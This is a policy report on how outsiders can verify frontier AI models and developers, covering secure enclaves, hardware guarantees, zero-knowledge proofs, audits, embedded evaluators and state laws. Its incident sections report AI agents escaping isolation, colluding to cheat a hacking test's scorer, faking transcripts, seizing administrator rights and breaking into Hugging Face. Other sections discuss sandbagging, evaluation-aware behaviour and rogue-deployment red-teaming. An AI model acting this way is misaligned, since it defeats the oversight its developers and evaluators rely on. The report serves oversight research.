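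Cloud companies have begun to use attestation to show customers which model they are getting. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a language model inside an Intel enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. Customers can check the enclave's report against that list. A regulator could use the same mechanism to confirm that a service runs only models that have passed a test, provided the regulator, not the company, approves the list.

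The start-up EQTY Lab certifies a model's history as well as its current state. Its software runs inside enclaves and produces a signed certificate for each step of an AI project, recording which data and code the developer used, where the step ran and who ran it. Each certificate contains hashes that link it to others, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its training data without seeing the data. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) describes a demonstration on MindEye 2, a medical imaging model, in which the certificates covered training, fine-tuning and benchmark tests on Intel and Nvidia chips in North Carolina.

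Morrison works for EQTY Lab and previously spent 17 years in the US government, including as a healthcare regulator. In that role, companies still sent her test results as PDFs, sometimes with screenshots pasted in. A signed certificate would be harder to fake. She put the overhead at 10 per cent of computing power, equivalent to 2,000 chips for a developer with 20,000. This is the company's own figure, from a short talk that did not explain how it was measured. Lucid Computing, the start-up with the H100 testbed, also makes attestation software.

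### Testing a model that nobody may see

Enclaves can protect both sides' secrets when an outsider tests a model. A developer that sees the test questions may train on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. With an enclave, each side can check the attestation report, send in its secret and receive only the score.

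In 2024, OpenMined ran a demonstration with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used an H100 in Microsoft's cloud and checked it through Nvidia's and Microsoft's attestation services. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what code to run. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but neither had a real secret at risk, and both could see the model's design.

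In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a version that a regulator could use. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the final score, and the statement goes into a public log. When the developer later offers the model to customers from another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the log and signs each answer. Unlike a secret test alone, this prevents a developer from submitting one model for testing and selling another.

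The Cambridge team tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic messages. Amazon's enclaves did not support AI chips, so the model ran on an ordinary processor, and the team had to compress its weights to 4 bits each to fit it into memory.

| | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, AI chip |
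|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct general-knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by about a tenth and roughly doubled the cost, because it required a larger machine. Running without an AI chip had a much larger effect. Schnabl and colleagues state that their method costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on an AI chip, but that figure leaves out the enclave. With the enclave included, the method costs about 48 times as much, based on their own prices. They expect that an enclave on an AI chip would reduce this to perhaps five times. The AI chip ran the model at 16 bits, and they attribute the lower accuracy in the other columns to the compression and a shorter limit on text length, not to the enclave.

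In August 2026 Google announced a test in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind for a proprietary "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the lightweight member of a 2025 model family, and ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. The nonprofit AVERI tested it with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

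Both sides also had code they wanted to keep private. A developer's program for running its model can contain trade secrets, but an evaluator who cannot read the program does not know whether it copies the questions and sends them out. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions do basic arithmetic, such as adding two tables of numbers, and cannot send anything out of the enclave. Whoever sets up the enclave has no special power over it except to switch it off.

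Google supplied the model, ran the cloud and helped write the technical paper. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the prompts, but OpenMined makes the software that managed the test. The evaluators relied on an enclave to protect their prompts from the company that owned the building. Enclaves are meant for this situation, but it is also the one in which a physical attack would be easiest. The test did not show that enclaves work for the largest models, which need many chips at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia's enclaves could not yet span several chips.

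### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Commercial attestation today shows which software is running, but treaty verifiers would want to know what the chip did. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second processor to every AI chip to find this out. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the work.

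The extra processor, called a guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can read all the data and instructions that go in or out. It shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys. The owner could also choose a version that destroys the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

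The guarantee processors in a data centre can combine their records into one signed claim, for example that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total or anything else about the run. They can also enforce rules, for instance by encrypting a model's weights so that only other approved devices could run it, or by refusing to continue a large training run that lacked a valid licence. The owner or a group of states could set the rules.

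The argument for the device is that rival states need a third party to inspect each other's data centres, and there is no person or organisation they all trust. They might trust a machine whose design is public. Governments could change the rules by updating the software as they learned more about the risks, without replacing the chips. Petrie and colleagues also think automatic enforcement would work where the threat of punishment fails, either because the offender does not fear it, as with some terrorists, or because the offender is a state too powerful to punish.

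Petrie and colleagues expect the parts for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees to come from technology developed for commercial customers. AI companies want to protect their weights from thieves, and that demand has already paid for enclaves. By April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support enclaves spanning several chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers changes to the chip, hardware added to existing chips, and changes to firmware or software. Software would be the quickest to install but also the easiest for an owner to undo. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of these guarantees is feasible, but they warn that early versions may be less secure and able to apply only simple rules.

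The main objection is that a device that can stop forbidden work can also stop permitted work. Whoever controls it could shut down another country's AI industry, hospital diagnostic systems or military systems. The proposal carries this risk because the guarantee processor could require a software update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. China has already objected to alleged backdoors in Nvidia's chips, so it is unlikely to welcome a chip with a disclosed backdoor.

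Petrie and colleagues answer some of this. Enforcement is optional, the design is public, and nobody could trigger the tamper circuit remotely because it is separate from the guarantee processor. Several states might also have to approve each change of rules. Baker and colleagues likewise urge caution about any check that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

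Shared control creates its own problem when the chips need regular updates. If five states control the updates and four must approve each one, any two could block the next update, and every chip would stop three months later. The states could avoid this by letting the chips keep running without an update, but then a state that disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. Making enforcement optional also offers limited reassurance if a later update can switch it on. A government worried about a remote shutdown would be safer with a device that can record traffic but has no connection through which to block it. Baker and colleagues place these guarantees outside the chip, alongside network taps, although the version Petrie and colleagues describe does much more than copy data.

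The device could confirm that a developer ran an agreed safety test, but it couldn't rule out that the developer had trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. With a language model, the secret numbers are usually the weights. The prover first gives the verifier a commitment to the weights. It can then prove that the model with those weights gives a certain output for a certain input. The verifier does not need to know what machine ran the calculation.

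To produce the proof, the prover expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, which are sums of powers such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks one of p possible points at random, a false equation has at most a d/p chance of passing. Some of these systems use a p of more than 10^76, so the chance is negligible. This is similar to the test that checks a chip's matrix multiplication against a random list of numbers, but the proof also hides the numbers in the calculation.

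This works for models of moderate size, but slowly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove the output of a model with 7 billion weights, and that the verifier checked the proof in 2.4 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model of that size. They also cite an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

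The 18-day figure is for proving each token separately. A verifier who already has the whole answer can ask for a single proof of all of it, just as a re-run can process a prompt and its answer together. That should take far less time, but still much longer than generating the answer.

Researchers have found two ways to reduce the wait. *NanoZK* (2026) divides a model into its layers and proves each one separately, using hashes to show that the output of one layer is the input of the next. Many machines can then work at once, which cuts the wait to about the time needed to prove the slowest layer but does not reduce the total work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover instead commits to every intermediate value and opens only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds. But each check covers only a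 small part of the calculation, and it reveals the weights along that path, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because training repeats a longer calculation many thousands of times. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and frontier language models are far larger.

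Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this cost by proving how well the finished model performs. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor reveal the text for the test, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The developer runs the model and proves the statement:

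v = L(f(θ, S))

Here θ stands for the secret weights, S for the auditor's text, f for the model, L for the scoring rule and v for the score. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and v lies in the agreed range. The same method could test how often a model refuses dangerous requests, or whether it predicts one group's writing less accurately than another's.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
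|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| zkLLM | One inference | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

Liang and colleagues estimated their figures without running a complete proof. They timed each kind of operation on an A100 chip with made-up numbers, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added them up. The commitment takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer makes it only once. If the estimate for 13 billion weights is right, proving a test with 500 passages of 512 tokens would take one chip about 18 hours. At that speed, a company could easily prove a test it ran once before releasing a model, but not every answer it gave a customer.

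The proof does not show how the model was trained, even though the system's name refers to training. A developer could pass with a model that it trained on forbidden data or with ten times the permitted computing power. The auditor's questions also stop being secret once the test begins, so the auditor needs new ones each time, whereas an enclave can keep them hidden. The developer might also serve customers with a different model from the one it committed to, and checking for that would require further proofs or re-runs of customers' requests.

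### Could rival states trust the same chip?

Baker and colleagues count security features in AI chips as one of their six layers of verification. These features give the closest view of what a chip is doing, and they might eventually leave less room for error than any other method. Some are already common because companies want them for their own security. But Baker and colleagues list severe problems: a state may not trust the supplier, existing chips may be too insecure to keep, and the software on a chip might disguise the job it is running. They expect a prover could get around this layer until researchers make substantial progress.

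They want engineers to publish open designs for secure boot, enclaves and tamper protection, and persuade the leading chip makers to adopt them. Inspectors would also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Cankaya disagrees most on this point, because he does not think anyone can rule out hidden functions in a complex chip. He wants researchers to give very low priority to building a complex chip that two rival states could trust. He also doubts that commercial chip makers could withstand a foreign government's hackers or refuse their own government's demands.

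The assumption that a chip's maker and operator will not collude is weakest when one state is verifying another. If China wants to check a US data centre full of Nvidia chips, both Nvidia and the operator are subject to American law, so the US government could secretly order them to collude. If the United States checks Nvidia chips in China, it has less to fear from collusion, but China has to keep its model weights on an American chip that sends reports to American inspectors. With Chinese chips, the two countries' positions are reversed. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into trusted execution environments, in some cases with physical access to the machine. A state that cheated would have indefinite physical access to every chip on its territory.

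Part of the disagreement is about time. Cankaya's system is for data centres that already exist, while a new generation of AI chips takes years to design and produce. Baker and colleagues describe what states could eventually build, and agree that external devices may be the best way to monitor existing chips. For an agreement between the United States and China in the next few years, Cankaya's caution seems right. That caution is much less persuasive for a national regulator checking a company, since both can usually accept the same chip maker and neither is likely to sabotage the chips.

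Rival states could also run the same test on chips from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this for audits, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. If an American and a Chinese chip gave the same score, sabotage by one country alone could not explain a false result. But both chips would have to hold the weights and the questions, so a single compromised chip could leak them. Cankaya's sealed facility would reduce that risk, because a compromised machine inside it would have almost no way to send anything out.

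## How can outsiders inspect a model and its developer?

Checks on chips and computations can show which model a company ran, but not whether the model is dangerous or whether the company follows its own safety rules. To find that out, outsiders have to test the model and examine its developer, and what they learn depends largely on what the developer lets them see.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. METR and other nonprofits do similar work.

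### Five levels of access

Each level of access lets an inspector check claims that the level before it cannot support.

1. An inspector with ordinary access sends the model requests and reads its answers, as a customer would. This can show that the product does something dangerous, such as writing a working cyberattack. If the model refuses, the inspector does not learn whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards got in the way.
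2. The developer can switch off the safeguards, such as the classifiers that block dangerous requests, or supply a version that it never trained to refuse. The inspector can then check what the model is able to do, which matters if someone later defeats the safeguards or steals the weights.
3. With the weights, the inspector can train the model further and study its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. A model that fails a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, may do much better after a little extra training. The inspector can therefore check whether a low score reflects a real limit.
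4. Training records include earlier versions of the model, the training data and the logs. They can show how the model came to behave as it does, for example whether the developer trained it on the test questions or rewarded it for cheating.
5. By interviewing staff and examining the models a company uses internally, the inspector can check claims about the company itself. Did it test every model its own researchers use? Did a manager overrule a failed test?

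Developers do not always grant these levels in order. For example, an inspector may be allowed to question the staff who trained a model but not to use the model itself.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks whether the developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the difference matters. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95 per cent of the AI agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An outsider could have tested every OpenAI product before release without encountering that model.

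In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had signed agreements not to disclose its findings, it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release the models.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote full audits, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The institute's proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), appeared the same month and recommends that auditors examine a company's AI systems, computing hardware and management together. If a company cannot account for its chips, for instance, it may not know what its staff are running,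 or it may be hiding a model from the auditor. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the findings.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
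| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of compute use; staff from across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or the chips |
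| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, attestation by chips and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Auditors rely less on the company's word at each higher level. At level 1, they take most of its statements at face value. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the company sells, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At level 4, auditors drop that assumption. Several independent teams would inspect the company, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to insiders who reveal unaccounted-for compute.

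Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. A pacing agreement would be hard to audit on that timetable because it would tempt companies to cheat, and levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and negligence but are poor at catching fraud.

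An audit also goes out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

They call their cost figures very uncertain. Several of them also work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, nonprofits that would carry out such audits, so they are not neutral about how much auditing the industry needs.

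### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July break-in shows what inspectors can do with good but limited access. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI chose the period they would investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test they were taking contributed.

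That test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported that this left gaps, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From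 this they estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

Comparing transcripts with messages is useful in any audit, because a company that removed transcripts would also have to remove the matching messages to avoid detection. OpenAI supplied both records here, so the comparison is not a full safeguard.

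The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not run it to test whether it would do the same again. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its repairs were adequate. It also did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

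Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free credits for this. The agents missed data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and tended to describe malicious acts too charitably. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

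At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained short passages that the agents had faked to test a technique for deceiving the scorer. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. Most verification proposals guard against a developer that falsifies its logs, but here an honest developer could have handed over logs that agents had falsified.

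### Why a passed test is weak evidence

A test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a model that fails might still succeed with better tools or a more skilful tester. Developers surround a model with software that lets it run programs, keep notes and work with other copies of itself, which can greatly change what it achieves. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents reached goals together that none could have reached alone, which a test of one agent at a time would have missed. Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

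Testers can also miss rare behaviour, just as a small sample of re-run jobs can miss rare cheating. If a model breaks a rule in one task out of 1,000, a tester who runs 300 tasks will probably see nothing wrong. A company that then runs 20,000 tasks should expect about 20 violations. That scale is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments.

The test may be faulty too. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. A perfect hacker would therefore score only 60 to 70 per cent, and an inspector who did not know this could mistake the shortfall for a limit on the model's ability. The impossible tasks also encouraged the agents to look for ways to cheat.

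Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the nonprofit Apollo Research, cites its earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get excellent results that reveal little about how it behaves in use. More realistic tests help, and inspectors can also study records of the model's ordinary work if the developer gives them access to its internal systems.

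Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually offer a way round this. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in the activations that accompanies a concept such as deception, and then check whether it appears while the model works. They do not yet have a complete list of such patterns, so a search that finds no sign of a hidden aim does not show that the model has none. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques (methods for making models pursue their developers' aims) among the doubts that remain even at their third level of assurance.

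An inspector can assume that the model is hostile and test the company's defences against it. The results then do not depend on whether the model behaves honestly in tests. METR did this at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside the company, pretending to be a malicious version of its model, Claude. His task was to work out how Claude could launch a "rogue deployment", an AI operating outside the company's control, without getting caught. The results of such an exercise are limited by the tester's imagination, and a more capable model might find routes that he overlooked.

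### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, after the July break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff.

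Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research followed in November.

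OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and the terms differ widely.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers, whether models attempt this in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
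- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the limits on access across the whole programme. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantial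 conversation, which could discourage employees from sharing bad news. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, because Apollo's months of access to unreleased models, training data and researchers come close to AVERI's level 2 but cover only one kind of risk.

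Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can test at least one of them. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the same terms, the public would not have learned of any tests on the research model behind most of the July attack.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that a developer should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. It also says that evaluators should have full editorial control.

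Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. If Accenture published a damaging report, it could lose that business as well as the evaluation contract. METR took no payment for its July investigation, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs of both. Nonprofits that refuse developers' money need another source of funding, and Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

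For now, each developer also chooses its own evaluators. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues worry that companies could shop around for lenient auditors. They propose standard terms of engagement, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, from level 3, payment from a source other than the audited company.

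The sharpest dispute was over who controls what evaluators publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

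The agreements with Apollo and Transluce partly remedy this by letting each organization say publicly how the restrictions affected its conclusions. For example, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI declines to vouch for it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not whether it was serious.

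The developers defend these limits on security grounds. Anthropic argues that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. It would rather let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters reports that the companies also fear evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

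These fears are reasonable, but the remedies would have drawbacks. Staff may be less candid if a colleague is watching the interview. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on working at two companies would force it to choose between them or at least keep separate teams, and the field has few qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from company mergers, in which a small team examines confidential records in a closed room and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Attested tests inside secure chips can protect a model's weights and the tester's questions, but not what an evaluator learns by talking to staff.

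Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. AVERI estimates that a level 2 audit costs at least $1 million, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But AVERI's estimates may be too low. The July investigation used about $400,000 of computing in six days, which is within the range AVERI gives for an entire level 1 audit.

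Voluntary access also affects evaluators who take no money. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right to access would not have had to weigh that risk.

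## What checks do laws and voluntary accords now require?

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to publish or file accounts of their own safety work, such as what tests they ran and what they found. Very few let an auditor or official examine the evidence or repeat the tests. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act among the disclosure laws, and presents Illinois' new law as a step towards independent verification. This description fits the American laws, but the EU's Act also lets officials test a model themselves.

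### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

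The text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives such a developer four main duties.

- It must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.
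- It must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. California normally allows 15 days.

The developer does not have to use an outside evaluator. If it used none, it can apparently say so and still comply.

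New York's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries. If New York's law had applied then, OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on the deception rule, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether its agents' behaviour met that rule.

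New York bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version in March. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists the earlier limits as $10 million and $30 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

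Neither state routinely checks whether the statements are true. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must review developers' incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad, so the department may eventually ask for more. But the reporting duties do not let officials test a model or search a company's records. State lawyers could demand documents after opening a case, but they would first need a reason to suspect a report was false. Developers may also black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, although they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

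### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. The law's disclosure duties resemble New York's. For example, large developers must regularly send Illinois' emergency agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

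From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The California Legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the emergency agency and the attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty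 of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

The Act requires developers to be checked, but it lets them write much of the standard. Each developer must have a framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and it chooses those thresholds itself. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon without a mistake. An auditor might truthfully report that the company kept its promise, even though a model that makes occasional mistakes could also be dangerous. Outside experts can read the published framework and object to the threshold, but the company does not have to change it.

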